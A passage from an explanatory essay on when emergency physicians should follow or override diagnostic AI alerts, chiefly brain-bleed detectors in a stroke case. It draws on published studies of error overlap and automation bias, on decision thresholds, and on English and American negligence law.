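Suppose the AI's overall sensitivity is still 95%, but it catches only 80% of the bleeds that the physician misses. It then finds 1,600 of those 2,000 bleeds instead of 1,900. To keep its overall sensitivity at 95%, it must miss only 100 of the 8,000 bleeds that the physician sees. If the false alarms stay the same, the probability of a bleed falls from 35.5% to 31.6% when only the AI flags one, and from 10.4% to 2.8% when only the physician suspects one.

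The second change is much larger and reverses a decision. At *H* = 9*B*, withholding the drug is no longer justified when only the physician suspects a bleed, because the 2.8% chance of a bleed is well below the 10% threshold. The number of bleeds that both the physician and the AI miss also rises from 100 to 400, so their agreement that a scan is clean is less reassuring.

Measurements suggest that 80% is, if anything, too high. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three bleed detectors on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The best detector found 90.3% of all the bleeds, but only 17 of the 24 (71%) that the on-call reader, usually a radiology resident, had missed. One of the weaker detectors found 64% of all the bleeds and three of those 24. The Geneva software, which found 84%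 of all the bleeds in its study, flagged six of the 12 that the residents had missed.

These numbers are small, but the true overlap is probably greater, because Järlevi and colleagues didn't recheck the scans that both radiologists and all three detectors had marked as clean. A bleed that all five missed was therefore recorded as no bleed.

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 head scans from Moscow hospitals. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had flagged. Khoruzhaya and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians and AI make errors by different mechanisms. But the AI missed only about 4% of all bleeds, so if its errors were independent of the radiologists', it would miss about half a case out of 12 on average. Independent errors would usually produce no shared misses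 in a sample this small, so the result can't show that the errors are more complementary than that.

Studies of other kinds of image also suggest that experts and AI make the same errors. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues trained five types of neural network on pictures of skin lesions and collected 190 that the networks got wrong. Six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience then diagnosed these images and 80 that every network had got right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the true diagnosis was 0.61 on the images the networks had got right and 0.08 on the others. Poor image quality was part of the reason. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the difference, but a drop almost to chance is hard to explain if experts and software tend to get different images wrong. In breast screening, radiologists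 also made more mistakes on the mammograms about which the AI was uncertain, Allegretto reports in *hybrid ai model shows success in breast cancer screening*.

Overlapping false alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose that misses are independent again, but that half of each reader's false alarms are on scans that the other reader also wrongly flags. The readers now agree on those scans, so fewer of the lone alerts are false. The probability of a bleed then rises to 51% after a lone AI alert and to 18% after a lone suspicion by the physician. A physician therefore needs to know whether the shared errors are misses or false alarms, because knowing only that errors are correlated doesn't show whether to raise or lower the estimate.

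### What researchers found when they checked the disagreements

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by collecting the disagreements and having an expert judge who was right. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, did this for 4,946 head scans from 18 hospitals in a German teleradiology network. They ran the software on old scans, so the radiologists had not seen its results when they wrote their reports. A neuroradiologist then judged the 162 disagreements without knowing which finding was the software's and which was the radiologist's.

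The Moscow study allows the same calculation for radiologists who could see the AI's output. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a comparison among women whom the clinic called back for further tests after breast screening.

| Study | Flagged only by AI | Flagged only by a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Kundisch and colleagues, bleeds | 29 of 117 correct (25%) | 33 of 43 correct (77%) |
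| Khoruzhaya and colleagues, bleeds | 12 of 305 correct (4%) | 45 of 49 correct (92%) |
| Diagnostic Imaging, breast cancer | 19 of 86 correct (22%) | 9 of 263 correct (3.4%) |

In the two studies of bleeds, a radiologist's lone finding was far more likely to be right than the physician's in the invented example, mainly because these radiologists hardly ever raised false alarms. In the German study, they did so in 0.2% of the scans without a bleed. If the invented physician had that false alarm rate instead of 4%, the probability that their lone suspicion was right would rise from 10.4% to about 70%, and they would be more accurate than the AI overall. An emergency physician who seldom reads head scans alone can't assume a radiologist's false alarm rate, so the 77% and 92% don't apply to them.

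The difference between 25% and 4% is probably due largely to whether a radiologist had the chance to check the AI's alerts beforehand. In Germany, nobody had considered the alerts before the neuroradiologist judged them. In Moscow, a radiologist could usually have checked a lone alert and had not accepted it. A physician who has gone back to the highlighted slice and still sees nothing is more like the Moscow radiologists, though less skilled. The 4% may also be somewhat too low, because the Moscow experts could see the radiologists' reports when they decided who was right.

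The counts from Stockholm come closest to the example. Between 30% and 49% of the alerts that the best detector raised and the on-call reader did not were correct. The exact share is unknown because the counts don't show how many false alarms the two had in common. The share was higher than in Germany, but the Stockholm researchers had excluded patients with brain tumours, which often cause false alarms.

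In breast screening, by contrast, flags raised only by the AI were right far more often than those raised only by a single radiologist. But these figures cover only women whom the radiologists decided to recall after discussion. They recalled just 86 of the 1,886 women whom the software had flagged, so they had already discarded most of the weak flags. Still, nobody should apply a rule drawn from head scans, such as "trust the human's lone finding", to mammograms.

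A hospital that only counts disagreements learns much less. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an American health system where radiologists used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Overall, the radiologists rejected 16% of the AI's positive results and 3% of its negative ones. The rejection rate for positive results fell from 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, but these rates don't show whether the radiologists had learned that the alerts were good or had stopped checking them.

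Later scans are only weak evidence of who was right. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the patient may have taken blood thinners for a month and recovered. Few patients had a second scan.

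### What it is worth to wait for a second reader

So far the physician has had to choose between treating and withholding treatment, but they could also wait 40 minutes for the radiologist. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's second paper on the subject, adds this kind of option. It gives two thresholds, between which the physician should get more information before deciding. Outside that range, the information isn't worth getting. For example, there would be no point in waiting if the physician would treat whatever the radiologist said.

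Suppose first that the radiologist is never wrong, that *H* = 4*B*, and that the AI and the physician err independently. Waiting then harms only the patients without a bleed, who get the drug later and lose part of its benefit.

In the stroke case, the best immediate choice was to withhold the drug. Waiting for someone to read the scan is better than ruling the drug out, however long the wait, as long as the drug would still do some good afterwards. Patients with a bleed don't get the drug either way, and patients without one get it late instead of never. So following the AI should mean delaying thrombolysis until the scan has been read, rather than ruling it out because of the alert.

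In the opposite case, where the best immediate choice was to treat, 400 of the 3,856 patients are bleeding. Treating everyone at once does harm worth 400 × 4*B*, or 1,600*B*. Waiting avoids that harm but delays the drug for the other 3,456 patients. It is the better choice only if each of them loses less than 1,600/3,456, or about 46%, of the benefit through the delay.

If a patient's symptoms began four hours ago, a 40-minute wait runs past the four-and-a-half-hour mark and could remove most or all of the benefit of treatment. The same wait probably removes much less of the benefit if the symptoms began an hour ago. The physician may therefore be right to treat the first patient at once and to wait before treating the second, even if their scans and AI results are identical.

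Waiting is less attractive when the AI and the physician tend to miss the same bleeds. If the AI catches only 80% of the bleeds that the physician misses, 100 patients in the mirror case are bleeding, and waiting is worthwhile only if its harm is less than about 12% of the benefit. The AI's negative result is then strong enough evidence that the physician should often act on it without a second opinion.

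A real radiologist also makes mistakes. The senior readers in Stockholm had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, which would lower the 46% to 44% if they did as well on the disputed scans as on the others. If the radiologist missed half of the bleeds among the disputed scans, the figure would fall to about 23%.

That second assumption may be plausible. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, four of them medical, to test a procedure in which a second person, who doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The second person backed the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

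The AI disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13%. By these rounded averages, the second person settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, which is no better than always adopting the AI's answer. The procedure still beat showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide by about four and a half percentage points, because people who saw correct advice that contradicted them took it only 34% of the time.

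The second reader's skill made a large difference. Compared with getting AI advice, having one of the best performers break the tie raised accuracy by 9.7 points for people of middling ability, while having one of the worst lowered it by 3.3 points. For the physician in the mirror case, waiting 40 minutes for a radiologist may well be worthwhile. Another emergency physician could look at the scan almost immediately, but will tend to miss the same bleeds as the first.

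## Facts about the case that should stop a physician from following

The physician may learn something that makes the alert less believable. Philosophers use the term *defeater* for a fact that removes the justification for relying on a source. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the source's conclusion. For example, a radiologist at another hospital may look at the scan and see no blood. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the source's reliability in this case without showing that its conclusion is false. If the physician discovers that the software analysed another patient's scan, the alert is no longer evidence that this patient is bleeding, but the patient may still be bleeding.

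In the invented stroke example, the patient has a 35.5% chance of a bleed when the AI flags one and the physician sees none. If a defeater completely undercuts the alert, the physician has only their own reading to go on, and the chance drops to 2.3%. If the alert still counts but a second reader who is as good as the physician also sees no blood, the chance drops from 35.5% to about 10%, assuming independent errors.

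A reason to doubt the alert is a reason to stop following it only if the doubt brings the risk below the action threshold. Either of these facts would do so if the threshold were 20%, but at 10% the second reader's opinion would leave the risk just above the threshold.

### Four conditions for setting an output aside

On the total evidence view, Lange holds that a user should withhold or revisit deference under four conditions. Lange wrote these conditions about what to believe, but they also apply to following a recommendation if the doubt is large enough.

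A physician should not follow a system's recommendation on a kind of case for which nobody has validated it. In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues tested brain-bleed detectors only on adults. They excluded scans taken with contrast dye, scans that didn't cover the whole brain, and scans with faults that made analysis impossible. The error rates they measured are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on a 15-year-old, or on a patient who moved throughout the scan. Movement blurs the image for the physician too, so repeating the scan is better than relying on either reading.

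The physician may also know that the system keeps making the same error. Suppose the hospital's records show that its detector often flags the bright streaks that thick bone causes near the base of the skull, and that this alert points to such a streak. If the software wrongly flags 20% of clean scans of this type instead of 4%, the chance of a bleed after a lone alert is about 10%, not 35.5%. That is still higher than the 2.3% chance without the alert. A tendency to raise false alarms is no reason to distrust the software when it reports no bleed.

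This condition only helps with errors that form a pattern. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* similarly argues that explanations are likely to resolve disagreements mostly when the error is systematic, because random errors are much harder to identify.

Lange's third condition is that a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, as the radiologist at the other hospital does. A hospital could partly automate this check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a rating and a coloured light based on the average of three language models from different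 families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both cues together, so the gain may not be due to the rating and light.

Finally, the physician may have evidence that the system plausibly didn't use. Suppose a language model ranks stroke as the most likely diagnosis, but a finger-prick test shows that the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low, which can cause the same symptoms. If nobody entered that result, the model couldn't have used it. Lange suggests that the user can give the AI the missing information and ask again. That works with a language model, but if the system is a detector that accepts only a scan, the physician has to weigh the missing information against its output themselves.

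### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* gives the classic example of evidence that a system lacks. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, it would no longer be sensible to rely on the formula.

The broken leg justifies overriding the formula because there is no real doubt that it happened, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is large and obvious. Broken legs are also so rare that the data behind the formula could hardly have reflected them. In the stroke case, an old calcium deposit that explains the bright spot comes close to this standard, but the patient's calmness and lack of a headache don't.

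Meehl's broken-leg example is easy to misuse, because clinicians tend to find such exceptions too often. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing human judgement with formulas in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the humans in only 6% to 16%.

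These comparisons don't show what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and may overrule it. In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians in that position identify too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. In one of their examples, a rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% when they had the rule's result, so they would have done better to accept it every time.

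Much of this research is about formulas that beat the clinicians by a wide margin, so a physician who reads scans about as well as the software has less reason to distrust their own objections. But a physician who wants to reject an output can still ask whether they would have given the same fact the same weight if the AI had agreed with them. If the physician and the software had both reported a bleed at that spot, the old calcium deposit would be an equally good reason to doubt both readings. A physician who thinks of the patient's calmness only after an unwelcome alert is probably looking for an excuse to dismiss it.

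### Defer, overrule or ask someone else

Pozzi and colleagues, like Lange, think the right response depends on the case. They accept that deferring to the AI, overruling it and seeking a second opinion are each sometimes right, but they reject all three as general policies.

Overruling has the most official support. The American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the EU's AI Act all call for humans to be able to override an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify when a clinician should do so, and that overruling a machine can also be a mistake. Their example is the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where someone overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. The example comes from outside medicine because hardly anyone has studied cases in which a clinician harmed patients by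 overruling a correct AI.

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2022) presents the best-developed version of the second-opinion approach. Under its "rule of disagreement", a physician whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI system's must get a second opinion from another physician. If the AI agrees with the physician, no further step is needed.

Kempt and Nagel reason that two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. They argue that an AI system can't take part in such an exchange, and that relying on its accuracy record means picking a side without resolving the disagreement. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. In their view, the physician may not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague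 can no longer bear responsibility for it.

Comparing the AI system to a radiologist who can't be reached seems to weaken the case against following it. If a good radiologist had reported a bleed and then become unreachable, a physician could quite reasonably withhold a drug that could kill a bleeding patient. The physician would be taking responsibility for their own cautious decision and wouldn't need anyone else to share it.

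More practically, there may be no time for a second opinion. Pozzi and colleagues point out that treatment for a clot in the lung works only if the patient gets it promptly, so waiting for another physician could cause the harm the second opinion was supposed to prevent. The second physician may also propose a third treatment, which would add to the disagreement.

Kempt and Nagel allow an exception where no doctor is available, because the duty to provide care then outweighs the worry about responsibility. They have in mind laypeople using diagnostic tools, but the same reasoning applies to a lone physician on a night shift who can't get a second opinion in time, since no rule can require an opinion that nobody can give. The rule of disagreement then leaves the physician without guidance on whether to treat, though it remains good advice where waiting would do little harm.

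### Changing the plan instead of choosing a side

Pozzi and colleagues think that all three approaches wrongly assume that one side's judgement has to prevail. They develop this with their imagined lung-clot case, in which the system recommends a full dose of blood thinners and the clinician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The system has been in routine use for five years and performs about as well as clinicians do. Medical guidelines don't settle whether a clot this small needs treatment in someone who bleeds easily.

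Dr Parker could prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues consider this better than choosing one of the two original plans, because the clinician learns from the output without giving up what they know about the patient. They also point out that both original plans are cautious. One guards against another clot and the other against a bleed, so the disagreement may be about which risk to accept.

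Still, a plan isn't better just because it lies between two others. Suppose the full dose has an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm from bleeding of 4, in arbitrary units. Its net value is 1, compared with 0 for no treatment.

| Plan | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short course with 70% of the benefit and 40% of the harm | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
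| Short course with 40% of the benefit and 70% of the harm | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |

The short course could therefore be the best of the three plans or the worst. The disagreement gives Dr Parker a reason to consider the short course, but they still need medical evidence that it keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm.

The stroke case has no obvious middle option. Half a dose of the clot-dissolving drug might still kill a patient who is bleeding, and might do too little for one who isn't. When the AI has found no bleed but the physician suspects one, the nearest compromise is to start alteplase, which is infused over an hour, and stop it if the radiologist finds blood. But if the radiologist takes 40 minutes, most of the dose will already be in the patient.

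The physician can still take other steps before deciding. Pozzi and colleagues list gathering more evidence and repeating the diagnostic process among the possible responses to a disagreement. In the stroke case, a nurse could prepare the drug while the physician repeats a blurred scan, sends the images to a radiologist elsewhere or asks a relative about earlier scans. These steps may settle the disagreement or shorten the delay. If they do neither, the physician must still decide whether to treat, and the advice to adjust the plan doesn't help with that decision.

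### When the physician and the system agree and are both wrong

Another weakness of Kempt and Nagel's rule is that it requires no further check when the physician and the AI agree. Rosenbacke (2025) calls it "false confirmation" when a clinician is wrong and the AI agrees with them. According to *AI and XAI second opinion*, Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand therefore want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees.

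Such errors are common in at least one dataset. In a reply to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) counted the outcomes when 109 clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each image first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's answer and explanation.

| Who was right at first | Readings | Clinician changed diagnosis | Wrong in the end |
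|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 853 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Only the clinician | 146 | 64 | 64 |
| Neither | 150 | 19 | 131 |

In 131 of the 413 final errors, the clinician had already made a wrong diagnosis and the AI agreed with it. This false confirmation accounted for about twice as many errors as clinicians abandoning a correct diagnosis because the AI disagreed. The AI's agreement is dangerous because it removes a reason to look again. Clinicians changed their diagnosis in 52% of the disagreements but only 8% of the cases where the AI agreed with them.

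*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Pathologists saw a wrong AI output in 120 of 5,264 readings, and their own diagnosis matched it in 93. That looks like a great deal of automation bias. But in 81 of those 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. (Twelve isn't negligible, because the pathologists can have been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120.)

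Jongsma and Sand's remedy would add a lot of work, because the AI agreed with the clinician in two-thirds of the melanoma readings and each of those would need another human reader. The remedy still makes more sense for melanoma than for stroke, because 15% of the melanoma agreements were wrong and a mole can usually wait a few days. In the stroke example, if the physician and the AI both read a scan as clean, the patient has about a 0.1% chance of a bleed, or 0.5% if the two tend to miss the same bleeds. That is too low to justify delaying the drug. The radiologist will read the scan later anyway, and the hospital can use those reports to find out how often both were wrong.

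### How well clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones

All of this assumes physicians can tell when an output deserves doubt, and experiments suggest they can do so only to a limited extent. In Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology questions, physicians who started with a wrong answer adopted the language model's correct one 64.3% of the time. Those who started with a correct answer kept it 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. Using their own judgement, physicians were right in 141 of these 219 disagreements. They would have been right in 171 if they had always adopted the model's answer.

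These physicians made more errors by wrongly overriding the model than through automation bias. They rejected 61 correct suggestions that would have fixed their mistakes, and abandoned 17 correct answers of their own. This is largely because the model was right in most of the disagreements, which gave the physicians many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The melanoma readings fit Meehl's warning even better. When clinicians rejected the AI's answer, they were right in only 82 of 242 cases. They accepted it in 55% of the disagreements where it was right and in 44% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of this is probably inconsistency, because clinicians who see the same image weeks later sometimes change their diagnosis whatever the AI says. They did so in 58 cases where the AI had agreed with their correct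 diagnosis.

By contrast, the 15 clinicians who had been more accurate than the AI were right in 26 of their 39 disagreements with it, but they abandoned the correct diagnosis in 12 of those 26. Overall, their errors rose from 26 to 38. Part of that rise is to be expected, because Wies and colleagues picked the clinicians with the best first scores, some of which will have been lucky. Even so, someone who reads better than the system should override it more often than these clinicians did.

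Training physicians to use AI doesn't seem to keep them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given a version without them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

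Experience gives physicians some protection against wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images. The residents chose the correct management in 84.0% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training and held steady among advanced ones.

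A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found much larger effects. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But the experiment was set up to produce trust. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than radiologists would expect after such a start.

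Time pressure matters for the physician in the stroke case, but only one experiment here varied it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, under time pressure for half of the images. In 560 assessments with AI, their estimates moved across a clinically important cut-off to the AI's side only 67 times, and 38 of those switches turned a right answer into a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The numbers are too small to support more than a description of this experiment.

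### Reading first, and knowing who is responsible

A common proposal is that clinicians form their own view before seeing the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a call for radiologists to read each image unaided and document their impression first.

The evidence that answering before seeing the AI's opinion improves accuracy is weak. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 clinicians to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own. Clinicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw it first did better by about nine percentage points. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored close to 90%, so the trial provides little evidence about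 whether answering first protects clinicians from a system that is often wrong.

There are other reasons to read first. A physician who has already seen the alert can't know what they would have concluded without it, and therefore can't tell whether the system and their own judgement are two sources or one. The estimate of 35.5% for a lone alert only makes sense if the physician's clean reading came first. (Recording a reading before and after the output may also influence how jurors see the physician.)

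The system's reading also has to be independent of the physician's. In the trial, clinicians who answered before using the language model then pasted their answers into it along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers, but they found signs that the answers affected its analysis anyway. A physician who types "I think this is a migraine, do you agree?" may therefore get agreement caused by the question rather than the findings. It is better to enter the findings without a proposed diagnosis.

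Reminding physicians of their responsibility may also help, but the timing seems to matter. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomised 96 physicians into groups that differed only in what they read about responsibility. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

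| What physicians read about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears it all | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| A reminder when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

The drop in the equal-responsibility group could be chance, but the gain from the reminder probably isn't. Physicians who got the reminder were also better at judging their own accuracy. They changed their first answer more often than the control group did, so the gain may have come from accepting good advice as much as from resisting bad advice. With only 24 physicians in each group and no real patients, the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the full-responsibility result is a useful warning to hospitals, because telling physicians that everything was their responsibility did not improve their accuracy.

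### What a physician can check in a few minutes

While waiting for the radiologist, the physician in the stroke case should read the scan and note what they see before opening the AI's result. If the two disagree, they can check that the software analysed the right scan, that the scan covers the whole brain, and that the patient didn't move. Then they can look at the flagged area again, compare it with any earlier scan, and ask a relative or the ambulance crew about anything that might explain it.

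Even specialists need extra time for this. One of the studies in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found that radiologists took a median of 74 seconds longer over scans that the AI had wrongly flagged as showing a bleed, and 65 seconds longer over those where it had missed one. An emergency physician will probably need more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians are more likely to defer to an output that is hard to verify, so how much they check may also depend on the product.

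The hospital should list the patient groups the system was tested on and its recurring false alarms on a single page that the physician can read in seconds. Without that page, the physician can apply only two of Lange's conditions, one by asking an available colleague and the other by looking for evidence the software didn't have.

If the physician finds nothing, a feeling that the alert must be wrong does not justify overriding it. The 35.5% risk is above the 20% threshold, so they should hold the drug until someone has read the scan. When the AI reports no bleed and the physician suspects one, a vague worry is likewise a poor reason to withhold the drug. A thin bright rim along the skull that the physician can point to is a good reason, especially if the rim is smaller than the smallest bleed the product can reliably detect.

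## When following the system meets the legal standard of care

A physician who made these checks and then followed the system may still have to defend the decision in court. A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the physician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them by doing so. Physicians owe a duty to anyone they treat, and causation is a separate problem, so the dispute here is over whether the physician met the standard.

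A bad outcome doesn't prove that a clinician fell short of the standard of care. As Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, English judges ask whether the clinician's choice was reasonable, not whether it was right. They also hold an inexperienced doctor to the same standard as a competent one doing the same job. A physician who seldom reads head scans alone therefore has a reason to seek help, but can't use that inexperience as a defence for misreading a scan.

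### The English tests

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctors had used neither a relaxant drug nor restraints to control the convulsions. Medical practice on this varied at the time, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. That body doesn't have to be the majority, and a judge can't find a doctor negligent merely because the judge prefers another responsible body's view.

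On its own, *Bolam* would protect any practice that enough respectable doctors share. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the experts' opinion must have a logical and defensible basis. In that case, doctors had not intubated a child who was having difficulty breathing. The judges accepted the expert view against intubation as reasonable, so the claim failed, but they made clear that a court may reject a medical consensus that lacks such a basis. In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend.

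Together, the two tests mean that two careful physicians can respond to the same alert in opposite ways without either being negligent. But a physician who followed the system needs an expert witness to explain why following it made sense, not just to say that "many of us would have done the same". The expert could do this by comparing the risk of a bleed with the harm of withholding the drug. Berz notes that the law doesn't require anyone to quantify a risk to the third decimal place.

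A doctor who follows a sound clinical guideline has strong evidence of reasonable practice, and one who departs from it should be ready to explain why. English judges often rely on guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technologies.

### American law and the role of custom

In most American negligence cases, evidence that defendants followed the usual practice in their trade helps them but doesn't decide the case. The law traditionally gave doctors more protection. Peters (2024) recounts in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that twentieth-century scholars agreed that customary medical practice was the standard of care. The usual reasons were that jurors can't judge medical questions and that doctors put patients before profit. As recently as 2017, Wisconsin's highest court affirmed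 a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

Many states have moved away from this rule. In a 2000 review, Peters found that courts in about 40% of states already judged physicians by what a reasonable physician would have done, not by what physicians usually do. In other states, judges defer to custom in theory but let experts testify about whether the care was acceptable.

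The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes "restatements" of the law, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its members approved one on medical malpractice in 2024. According to Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a physician meets the restatement's standard if comparable providers in comparable circumstances would regard the physician's care, skill and knowledge as competent. Common practice still counts as evidence, but a jury may decide that it isn't good enough.

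Markus, summarising the restatement for emergency physicians, adds that following an appropriate guideline is enough to meet the standard, while departing from one isn't negligent in itself. The resources available to the physician also count, so a court should not judge a physician with no radiologist in the building as if one were nearby. But states can adopt the restatement as slowly as they like. The abstract of a *JAMA* article, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), warns physicians that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

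Peters argues that replacing a custom-based standard with a reasonable-care standard makes physicians legally safer when they try a scientifically defensible innovation and less safe when they stick to an obsolete practice. The change therefore makes it easier to defend following a good AI system when it departs from usual practice, and harder to defend ignoring it.

### Advice that matches usual practice and advice that doesn't

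Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) gave the standard analysis of physicians' liability in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Their table classifies cases by whether the AI recommends the standard treatment or a different one, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it. They assume that patients are harmed only if given the wrong treatment.

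| AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, right for the patient | No harm, no liability | Harm, liability |
| Standard treatment, wrong for the patient | Harm, no liability | No harm, no liability |
| Non-standard treatment, right for the patient | No harm, no liability | Harm, no liability |
| Non-standard treatment, wrong for the patient | Harm, liability | No harm, no liability |

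The physician is liable in only two of the eight cases, both of which involve a non-standard treatment that harmed the patient. The AI's advice does not affect liability, so a physician who gives the standard treatment is safe whatever the system recommended. Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* reported that the safest course was therefore to use AI to confirm current practice, not to improve on it. A physician who did this would lose most of the benefit of a system that is better than current practice.

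Price and colleagues expected this to change. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, they predicted that relying on AI to depart from usual care would become a defence well before courts held physicians liable for rejecting its advice. American courts generally protect a physician who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Once a respectable minority acts on a system's advice, those physicians have a defence, but so do physicians who continue with usual care.

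The 2024 restatement could speed up both changes, since a jury that can reject custom may forgive a sensible departure from it and may also blame a physician for clinging to it. AI is also becoming part of ordinary practice. Berz reports that British hospitals already use it for rapid assessment of stroke scans, among other things. (Mock jurors may already be more forgiving of physicians who follow AI than the table implies.)

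Court decisions remain scarce. No reported case appears to settle whether a physician was negligent for following or rejecting a diagnostic AI system. Berz discusses none, and argues from older cases far removed from diagnostic AI, including ones about contraceptive pills and a cricket ball hit out of the ground. A claim that the law "requires" or "forbids" a physician to follow an alert is therefore a prediction about how a court would rule.

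The table also fits the stroke case badly, because a bleed detector doesn't recommend a treatment and the dispute is only over whether the patient is bleeding. The standard is therefore what a competent physician does when an alert conflicts with their own reading, and there may be no settled custom for that. Peters notes that when no prevailing practice exists, experts have to testify about what good medicine requires. A physician who can give reasons for following the alert is then in a much stronger position than one who can only say that the software is accurate.

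### When a physician may, must and must not follow

Berz gives the fullest account of how English law should treat these disagreements. It covers systems that analyse data such as scans, but not chatbots or other generative AI. Berz begins with the conditions for using a system lawfully, which in Britain and the EU are regulatory approval, shown by a UKCA or CE mark, and the patient's informed consent. Using an unapproved device would be strong evidence of negligence.

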